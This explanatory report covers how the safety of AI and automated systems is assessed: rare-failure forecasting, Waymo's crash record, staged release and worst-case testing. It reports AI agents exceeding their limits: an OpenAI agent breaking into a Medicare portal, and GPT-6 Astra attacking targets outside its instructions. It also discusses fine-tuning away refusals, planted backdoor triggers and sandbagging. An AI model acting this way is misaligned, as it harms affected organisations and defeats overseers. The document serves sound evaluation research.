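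Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the true value. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates matter because they give the developer false reassurance.

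The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by far more. The method did better in a separate experiment on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average. All the models date from 2024, and no forecast went beyond about a thousand times the number of queries tested. Forecasting from 10,000 test cases to 10 million uses would be at the edge of that range.

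### Estimating from inside the model

This kind of forecast needs test queries that sometimes produce the bad behaviour. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to make some estimates without such queries. They estimated how often random input would make very small language models, with one to four layers, choose a particular next word or word fragment. To get the correct probabilities for comparison, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input. They then selected outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

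Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the rare output. In importance sampling, the researcher draws inputs from a distorted source in which the event is much more common, then corrects for the distortion. Each occurrence of an input that is 1,000 times more common in the distorted source than in the original one counts as a thousandth of an occurrence.

The other two methods use numbers computed inside the model and work even if the rare output never appears in testing. The better one resembles a way of estimating flood risk. Suppose a town floods when a high tide coincides with a strong wind, and this has not happened in a year of records. If tides and winds are independent, an engineer can pair every day's tide with every day's wind to get 133,225 imaginary days from 365 real ones. The share of these days on which the town would flood is an estimate of the risk.

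Wu and Hilton did the same with the model's internal state just before it chooses a word. They split each recorded state into two uncorrelated parts, paired every first part with every second part, and counted how many of the combinations would produce the rare output. With this method, 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion combinations. But uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other, and if they do, the estimate is wrong.

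Searching for inputs gave more accurate estimates than the internal methods in these experiments. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, though the simpler of the two internal methods barely did. Wu and Hilton remain interested in internal methods because a search can fail completely. In their example, a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic function, so nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output, but it is easy to calculate how often that output should occur. A model that behaves badly only when it recognises real use might pose a similar problem.

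*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the same small models. Its method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as a run of 30 heads, which happens about once in a billion attempts, is made up of tosses that each have an even chance. The method starts with a large set of internal states and keeps those closest to producing the rare output. It then makes slightly altered copies of these and repeats the process until some states produce the output. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

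The pairing method tended to overestimate how likely the rarest events were. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another. Which of the two scored better depended on how Parulekar and Liu weighted the errors. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the pairing method scored better because it tended to overestimate. The search methods often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero, which would be the most dangerous mistake in a safety assessment.

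Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are diagnostic evidence and do not certify a model as safe. Nobody has shown that the method works on models of modern size, or on natural prompts and whole answers. Even the reference values are uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu also describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to what a triage developer needs. That team estimates how often a fixed query produces a harmful full answer by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harm and then correcting for the steering.

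### What breaks the calculations

The rule of three assumes independent cases, but test cases are often related. If the adviser's 10,000 cases were 100 stories in 100 wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the developer would effectively have 100 cases. The upper bound would be 3%, or 300,000 fatal errors a year. ChatGPT Health's test had this structure, with 16 versions of each description. Related queries also make the forecasts of Jones and colleagues less reliable, because ten near-copies of one bad query provide little information about where the line should go.

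A bound that was correct when the developer calculated it can become wrong when operating conditions change. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 test cases concerned infants. Passing all 100 supports no tighter bound than 3% on the rate of fatal errors for infants. This matters little while infants account for 1% of cases, but if a health service starts recommending the adviser to new parents and that share rises to 20%, the bound allows up to 60,000 fatal errors a year among infants. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source. Wu and Hilton's estimates likewise hold only for the type of input the researcher specified, although that type can be broad enough to include unlikely situations.

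Users who search for failures, maliciously or not, break the assumption that cases arrive at random. A patient who would rather not go to hospital might reword a question until the adviser says that staying at home is fine. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing that answer, 20 attempts have about a 2% chance. Someone who finds a wording that reliably causes a failure can also post it online. A failure that occurred once in 10 million ordinary queries then happens whenever anyone copies that wording. Jones and colleagues leave out attackers who adapt to the model's answers. An estimate of the failure rate for such users has to start from a deliberate search for failures.

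Strictly, the rule of three applies to one fixed system, so the count of clean cases returns to zero with every model update. An assessor might carry over some confidence from the previous version as prior knowledge, but D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained models with equal scores can behave differently, which is a reason to carry over less. If the developer updates the adviser every month, each version will handle about 830,000 cases before it is replaced. Even if somebody checked all of those cases and found no fatal errors, the assessor could only conclude that the version makes no more than about 36 fatal errors per 10 million uses.

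## The record of systems in use and the comparison with people

An operating record, the log of what a system did on real cases and what happened afterwards, can supply evidence on a scale that tests rarely reach. Its cases come from actual use, so there is no need to guess whether they are realistic, at least for the places and users the record covers. It can also include actual injuries, whereas test results are usually counts of answers that an expert marked wrong.

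Gathering a record of use means exposing people to the system before the evidence exists. By June 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis had travelled 271 million miles. The company's figures imply about 183 crashes in which someone was hurt, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. The exposure looks justified now, but nobody could have known that ratio in 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, and the pedestrians who shared the streets with the early cars had not agreed to be part of a trial.

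### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The company's own researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers. The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check them.

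In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study that used crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Driverless car companies have had to report scrapes that most people would ignore, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

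| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crash worth reporting to police | 64 | 200 | 68% | 59–75% |

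Most of the crash counts are back-calculated from the published percentages. The intervals are calculated from the counts with the standard (Poisson) formula for rare events, treating the human rate as exact. They cover chance variation but not errors in the comparison, which could matter more.

Waymo adjusts its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers upward to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. Without this correction, the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers would drop from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would drop from 82% to about 74%. Some correction is clearly right, but the 32% is a national estimate, and reporting may differ from city to city. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel with nobody inside to get hurt, which could distort the comparison. This probably explains little of the result, because airbags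 deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

The result also varies by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The San Francisco figures differ partly because the two studies count different crashes. For injury crashes alone, across all four cities, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%. Waymo's weighting towards busier districts may explain some of the remaining difference.

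Even the independent study needed mileage figures, which Waymo provides voluntarily and other companies do not publish. The researchers attributed 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise, a rival firm, but could not tell whether that was many or few for the distance its cars had driven.

Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but that figure assumed no deaths and used the national death rate, which Waymo advises against because crash rates differ so much between places. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. It points instead to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who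 started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

The serious-injury result is convincing for all cities combined but weak for individual cities. According to Waymo (2026), human drivers in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance its cars had covered there by March, and its cars had none. A fleet with the same serious-crash rate as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

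None of these figures covers driving in snow or on freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. A regulator in a snowy city would have to treat the record as indirect evidence.

### The choice of human driver

The human drivers in Waymo's comparison include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The company defends including them by saying it wants to know how its cars change safety on the roads as they are now. A careful driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi needs to know whether it is safer than her own driving, and it could be more dangerous than that even if it is safer than the average driver.

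In Britain, Parliament chose a stricter comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to frame its safety principles so that approved vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on those principles, explains that this is a higher standard than the average driver, who may be competent but not always careful. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier considered two alternatives, one requiring only that the vehicles be safer overall than the average driver and the other comparing them with a driver who never causes an accident.

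Whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and that impaired or distracted drivers cover 5% of that distance but have 40% of the crashes. The other drivers have 60 crashes over 95% of the distance, which is equivalent to about 63 over the full distance (60 ÷ 0.95). A driverless car that has 70 crashes over the full distance has 30% fewer than the average driver but about 11% more than a sober, attentive one.

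Waymo's injury-crash rate on this scale is about 18, so its cars would pass both tests. For attentive drivers to match that rate, the impaired and distracted 5% of driving would have to account for about 83% of injury crashes, which is hard to believe. But nobody has measured the attentive driver's rate. Police record how many crashes involve alcohol, but there is no good record of how many miles people in a given city drive drunk or sober.

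Researchers have tried two substitutes. Waymo uses simulations to compare its system with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for all human drivers and for people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for the newer cars, and property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower. The choice of comparison group made little difference, although driving a newer car is not the same as driving carefully.

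The Department for Transport proposes to judge careful and competent driving mainly by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law, rather than by a crash rate. It decided against a numerical target because British pilots will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one, and because crash statistics only become available after approval. The department expects vehicles that behave carefully to produce safe results. This assumption is plausible for people, but a machine could drive faultlessly for months and then fail in a way that no careful person would, so the government will still need the operating record to check it. The Act requires the government to report every year on how approved vehicles perform.

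Some people consider any standard based on human performance too low. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) welcomes the IIHS result but calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard.

### The case for releasing cars that are 10% better

With the same invented figures, a car only 10% safer than the average driver would have a rate of 90 and fail the British test badly. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argue for allowing such a car on the road anyway. *The Enemy of Good*, their 2017 report for RAND, compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

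In *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, RAND modelled 500 scenarios that varied when the cars arrived and how quickly they were adopted and improved. Waiting did not reduce total long-term deaths in any scenario, and the totals ranged from similar to more than half a million higher. Early release also led to fewer deaths over the first 15 years in nearly all scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the savings at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

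The reasoning is that a car slightly safer than the average driver saves some lives as soon as people use it, and that early release also brings much safer cars sooner if developers learn from cars on the road.

Most of the projected benefit of releasing self-driving cars early depends on the release helping the cars improve. About 35,200 people died on American roads in the year before the debate that RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes. If cars that were 10% safer had replaced every human driver overnight, they would have saved about 3,500 lives a year, or 106,000 over 30 years. If they drove only a tenth of the miles, they would have saved about 350 a year. To save several hundred thousand lives, the cars would therefore have to become much safer, partly because of early release.

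Waymo's history gives this premise limited support. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an early study by the company found that its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. After 271 million miles, the figure is 82%. The cars may have improved more than this suggests, since the company moved into harder districts and the later figure still includes the early miles. The reduction in serious-injury crashes grew from 85% at 56.7 million miles to 95%, but this is based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars were already far more than 10% better than human drivers when these records began, so the records are not a test of the policy Kalra and Groves recommend. Much of the learning might have come from supervised driving and simulation, which do not require releasing a mediocre car to the public.

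Early release could also slow progress. Suppose that driverless cars do a tenth of the driving, and that a terrible crash leads regulators to delay the 90% safer version by a year. That version would have saved about 3,170 lives, compared with 350 for the cars already on the road. The delay would therefore lead to about 2,820 more deaths, about as many as the early cars would prevent in eight years. Nobody knows how likely such a delay is, and a delay caused by excessive caution at the start would lead to deaths in the same way.

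Total deaths also don't show who is harmed. Deaths could fall from 1,000 to 900 while pedestrian deaths rose from 200 to 300, if the cars protected their passengers well but failed to notice people on foot. This would be an improvement by Kalra and Groves's totals. It would count against the car under the Department for Transport's draft principles, which require it to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Waymo's record is reassuring here, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

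A system can crash less often overall and still fail in new ways. Comparing the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does for all companies that file federal reports, can help identify these failures. This method works without the missing mileage data, but it can't show whether crashes are more or less common overall. In Waymo's injury data, rear-end crashes make up about 48% of the total, compared with 17% for human drivers. Yet there were only about half as many of these crashes as expected, 88 rather than 169. Their share was higher because other crashes, especially at junctions, fell much further below the expected number.

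Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The smaller reduction might reflect unexpected braking, or only that Waymo can't control the driver behind. A driverless car could also make mistakes that people almost never make, and a strong overall record would not give the victims' families a reason why such a mistake was acceptable. Defenders of early release can answer that the people drunk drivers would have killed have families too, though nobody will ever know who those people are.

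### Failures that came to light in use

Crashes are relatively easy to count because they leave damaged cars and injured people, but other failures can go unrecognised for a long time. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud, and it falsely accused more than 20,000 people. MIDAS could issue a finding of fraud without staff review. Someone who never sees such an accusation, perhaps because they have moved house, does not contest it, and so looks much like a guilty person in the agency's files. Counting unchallenged accusations as correct would therefore have made the system seem more accurate than it was. Operating records can reveal this kind of error only if someone independently investigates a sample of cases.

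Hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before outsiders had tested it properly. Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with their record systems, sold the tool. When University of Michigan researchers checked it in 2021, it missed 67% of sepsis cases. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which only 12% of the tool's alerts were correct, so staff would have had to respond to about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis.

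Epic had reported much better performance. Researchers often summarise a model like this by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83, from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and got 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside studies of the model. The tool could have worked as advertised at one hospital and slightly worse than guessing at another, so each hospital needed its own data to find out how well it performed there.

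The third case involves an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and read internal program files. OpenAI had not released this agent to the public, and it lacked the usual safeguards, but it was working on the live internet and its actions affected real systems.

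By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the Australian government about it on 10 September, using an address meant for public tip-offs, and staff first noticed the email the next day. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

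OpenAI presumably had the relevant logs from the first day, but they became useful evidence only when someone searched them for this kind of behaviour. An assessor who had asked in July whether the agents had ever broken into a government system would probably have got the wrong answer. When a developer offers a clean operating record as evidence, the assessor needs to know who looked for failures, what they looked for and how long a failure usually takes to surface.

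### New versions and staged release

Developers respond to failures by changing the system, and each change makes the old record less informative. The IIHS study covers software that Waymo ran between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's own figures combine every version since its driverless service began, because separating them would leave too few miles per version for a precise comparison. The company argues that recent versions account for most of the miles, since its fleet has grown quickly, and says it evaluates every new version separately before release.

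After a software change, a large fleet can rebuild some of the safety evidence quickly. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark. By the rule of three, a new version would have to drive about 14.3 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so its whole fleet would need about three and a half weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles without one, or about 16 months, and Waymo might well have changed the software again by then.

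How much of the old record still applies depends on the change. Correcting one street on a map probably leaves most of it intact, while replacing the driving model leaves much less. The old record can also underestimate how well the new version performs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92, well above the first version's average. The updated model still produced many false alerts and performed quite differently across institutions, so the researchers want each hospital to check it locally.

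Developers can reduce the risk of gathering a new record through staged release, giving the system to a few users or one city first and expanding only if the results are good. According to IIHS, Waymo expanded from Phoenix to San Francisco after two years and to Los Angeles a year later, and started a small service in Austin in 2024.

Staged release helps most when failures take time to notice. Suppose the triage adviser, which is used 10 million times a year, makes a fatal error once in 100,000 uses. Suppose also that its developer takes 54 days to find and stop the problem, as long as OpenAI took to document the Medicare incident. If everyone has the adviser from the start, it will handle about 1.5 million cases in that time and make about 15 fatal errors. If only 1% of users have it, the expected number of fatal errors is 0.15, so most likely nobody dies.

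A first stage with no fatal errors is weak evidence that the adviser is safe. With the same numbers, a 1% pilot would handle about 100,000 cases in a year and have a 37% chance of no fatal errors. A developer who then expanded to everyone would have followed the procedure correctly, but the adviser would still make about 100 fatal errors a year. A longer or larger pilot would provide better evidence, but it would also expose more people to the risk and delay the benefits if the adviser was safe.

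The first users may also differ from later ones. People who sign up for a pilot are perhaps more comfortable with technology than those who get the system by default. The developer's staff can also watch a small group more closely than a large one. Some failures become likely only once a system is widely used, when people share ways of misusing it or many hospitals depend on the same model. And if a single failure could be catastrophic, as with an agent that can break into other organisations' computers, a small first stage does not necessarily limit the harm.

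## Worst-case evaluation and mathematical guarantees

Worst-case evaluation deliberately looks for cases likely to make a system fail. Random test cases are a slow way to find a rare fatal error, but a tester who knows which patients an AI triage adviser handles badly might find one in an afternoon. The tester then knows that the error exists, but not how often it will happen in use.

### Mean, tail and maximum loss

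Suppose the developer runs three versions of the adviser on the same 1,000 cases and scores the harm in each case. An unnecessary appointment counts as 1 unit, a few days in hospital as 50, and a lasting injury as 200 or 300, depending on how bad it is.

| Loss in one case | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989 cases | 799 cases | 950 cases |
| 1 | 10 cases | 200 cases | none |
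| 50 | none | none | 50 cases |
| 200 | none | 1 case | none |
| 300 | 1 case | none | none |
| **Mean loss** | 0.31 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| **Mean of the worst 1%** | 30.9 | 20.9 | 50 |
| **Maximum loss** | 300 | 200 | 50 |

For Version 1, the mean loss is (10 × 1 + 1 × 300) ÷ 1,000 = 0.31. The worst 1% consists of ten cases, one with a loss of 300 and nine with a loss of 1, so their mean is 309 ÷ 10 = 30.9. Financial risk managers call this kind of tail measure expected shortfall. The maximum loss is 300, the loss in the single worst case.

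Each measure favours a different version. The maximum favours Version 3, which puts 50 people in hospital while the other two each seriously injure one person. Most people would think that a bad choice, and the maximum makes it because it ignores how often a loss occurs. The maximum is more useful when the largest loss is worse than any number of smaller ones. It is also useful when somebody can cause the worst case on purpose, because its frequency in ordinary use is then a poor guide to the danger.

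These maximums cover only the 1,000 cases in the test. Let X be the set of all uses of the system under consideration, and let L(x) be the loss that results from use x. The maximum loss is the largest value of L(x) for any x in X. Adding uses to X can raise the maximum but never lower it. If X includes cases in which patients reword their question until the adviser tells them to stay at home, Version 3's maximum might rise from 50 to 1,000, the loss assigned to a death.

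If X includes everything anyone could conceivably do, every version can contribute to a death, and so can a first-aid manual. A regulator who required a low maximum loss over that set would have to forbid everything. A developer who claims a worst-case loss of 50 therefore has to state which inputs and uses the claim covers, and a buyer has to check that the developer hasn't excluded any just because they would raise the figure.

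### How a worst-case evaluation works

A worst-case evaluation has five steps:

1. The evaluators choose the harm they are looking for.
2. They state the allowed conditions, such as who is using the system, which tools it has and which safeguards are switched on.
3. They set the effort, in money, time, computing power and skill.
4. They search for the worst result within those limits.
5. They report that result and how hard it was to reach.

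The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published a test of this kind in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how AISI built a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, then told AI models to take control of its research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

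The cost matters because many more people can afford an attack that costs $168 than one that costs $10 million. The conditions also matter. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

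The models might also be able to do more than they did in the test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI described the results as the minimum the models can do, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed at all. Better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve its performance. In an earlier evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI stopped at 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) while performance was still rising. Reporting only the best result, without this limit, would have made the model look less capable than it was.

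### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and change its parameters. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically estimated the danger by measuring how often the models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, whereas a determined attacker would train the model to stop refusing.

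The team at OpenAI therefore tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss before releasing it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity.

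One of the biology tests shows how much ability a model's refusals can hide. On written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the ordinary version of the model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, but after training it beat the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the trained versions with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, the trained model scored below o3 on every in-house test but one, where it led by one point. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference, and no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team estimated that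 the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking puzzles. An attacker working offline might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to avoid detection on a live system probably could not.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach the High level. The findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

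The team also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the released version. Comparing marginal risk helps with the problem of an unlimited worst case, because evaluators check whether a release makes the worst outcome any worse. The team did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so if anything they overestimated the difference gpt-oss would make.

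Marginal comparisons can miss a gradual rise in risk, because a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only slightly to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

OpenAI's researchers also say that their tests may have underestimated what gpt-oss could do. Their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try adding back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI both tested the model for danger and decided whether to release it, which is one reason people ask for outside testers.

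Open-weight models raise a further difficulty because the developer can't recall them. The 2025 result depends on the training methods available that year, but an attacker can download the model now and use whatever methods exist in 2028. This may not matter much, because by then the attacker would probably prefer a newer model. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

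### GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off

Wallace and colleagues looked for harm that a malicious person could do with a model. In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether a model might do harm without being asked. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a security-testing task in a simulated environment and told it which systems it was allowed to attack. They switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of dangerous activity.

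A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack, against targets outside its instructions, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

These figures are averages over runs, but AISI chose the conditions to bring out one kind of failure, so multiplying 29.2% by the number of people using Astra would not give a valid estimate of how many attacks to expect. The figure does show that the behaviour recurs under these conditions, rather than appearing once in thousands of attempts.

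OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from its own tests in realistic browsing and office settings, where Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or bypassing controls. Both results could be right, so a company might reasonably prefer Astra for office work and Sol for security testing.

One way to dispute AISI's result is to argue that some of Astra's attacks were misunderstandings. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. However, it sometimes went ahead even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic, and it still attacked occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

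Astra might also have behaved differently if it had believed the targets were real, which AISI considers the main limitation of the test. The newsletter Transformer quotes AISI's finding that Astra frequently considered whether it was in a simulation, but also AISI's reply that this is not very reassuring. In earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then went beyond their instructions in the real world.

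The public version of Astra has safeguards designed to block this behaviour, so the test is better evidence about the model than about the product. But models sometimes run without such safeguards, as did the internal OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Ideally, a buyer would see results with the safeguards on and off, since the difference shows how much depends on the safeguards working.

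Searching for worst-case behaviour under harsh conditions can itself cause harm. In another exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times with classifiers off and internet access on, to match what a capable attacker could do. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it has since changed its security arrangements. How hard evaluators can safely search is therefore limited by how well they can contain the system.

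### When accuracy falls and robustness improves

The Astra results compare different models, but Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that ordinary performance and performance under attack moved in opposite directions within one model. Singh trained language models to play a repeated game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. The training rewarded good results in the game and moral reasoning, as scored by another AI model. Singh then tested the models with and without five kinds of adversarial instruction.

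The table gives results for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters. The accuracy figures come from 200 questions in ETHICS, the benchmark of everyday moral judgements. The other figures come from a separate set of 30 scenarios in which the model chooses an action. Scores in this set range from 0 to 1, and lower scores are more ethical.

| Measure | Before moral training | After moral training |
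|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ETHICS, no attack | 78.0% | 66.5% |
| Score in scenarios, no attack | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Average deterioration over five attacks | 0.162 | 0.031 |
| Score under the most effective attack | 0.265 | 0.125 |

The trained model got 133 of the 200 questions right, compared with 156 for the original. Singh checked that this drop came from changed judgements rather than garbled answers. But the average deterioration under attack fell by about four-fifths. The original is the better choice on accuracy alone, but someone worried about manipulation would probably pick the trained model.

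The improvement looks smaller in a worst-case evaluation, because 0.031 is an average over five attacks. Under the most effective attack, the original model deteriorated by 0.217 (0.265 − 0.048) and the trained model by 0.093, a reduction of a little over half. In a smaller model with 9 billion parameters, average deterioration fell from 0.180 to 0.061, but the score under the most effective attack worsened slightly, from 0.246 to 0.288. With only 30 scenarios, a difference that small could be chance.

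Singh also ran a larger experiment with 205 scenarios, in which the training included some attacks. Average deterioration fell from 0.175 to 0.030, and a version trained with random rewards hardly improved, which suggests that the moral content of the rewards mattered. The original model's worst score over the five attacks was 0.280. When Singh added two variants of the most effective attack, the same model's worst score rose to 0.322.

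The study is limited because one research group wrote the scenarios and decided how ethical each action was, nobody checked the AI judge against human moral judgements, and the accuracy and robustness figures come from different tests. It also does not show that moral training always reduces accuracy. But a hospital could not dismiss a drop of 11.5 percentage points as a trade-off for safety, because most patients are not trying to manipulate the adviser and would get worse answers.

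### What a failed search shows

Testing can prove that a failure exists, but a search that finds none is harder to interpret because the testers may have looked in the wrong place. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. In an extreme case, somebody could plant a trigger in a model that would be cryptographically hard to find for anyone who didn't already know what the trigger was.

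Failed searches can still count for something, depending on how good the search is. Suppose that an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the triage adviser has a certain dangerous flaw. If the testers would find such a flaw 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it is there after a failed search is:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a particular flaw, and testers would find that flaw only 20% of the time if it existed. If they find nothing, the chance that the system has the flaw is still 44%. So a developer who reports that testers found nothing should also show that they would probably have found the flaw if it existed.

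Evaluators can measure this by planting flaws and counting how many the testers find. AISI ran a similar exercise, called an auditing game, to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sandbagging is especially worrying for worst-case evaluation because if a model hides its abilities, a thorough search that fails to find them will look like evidence of safety.

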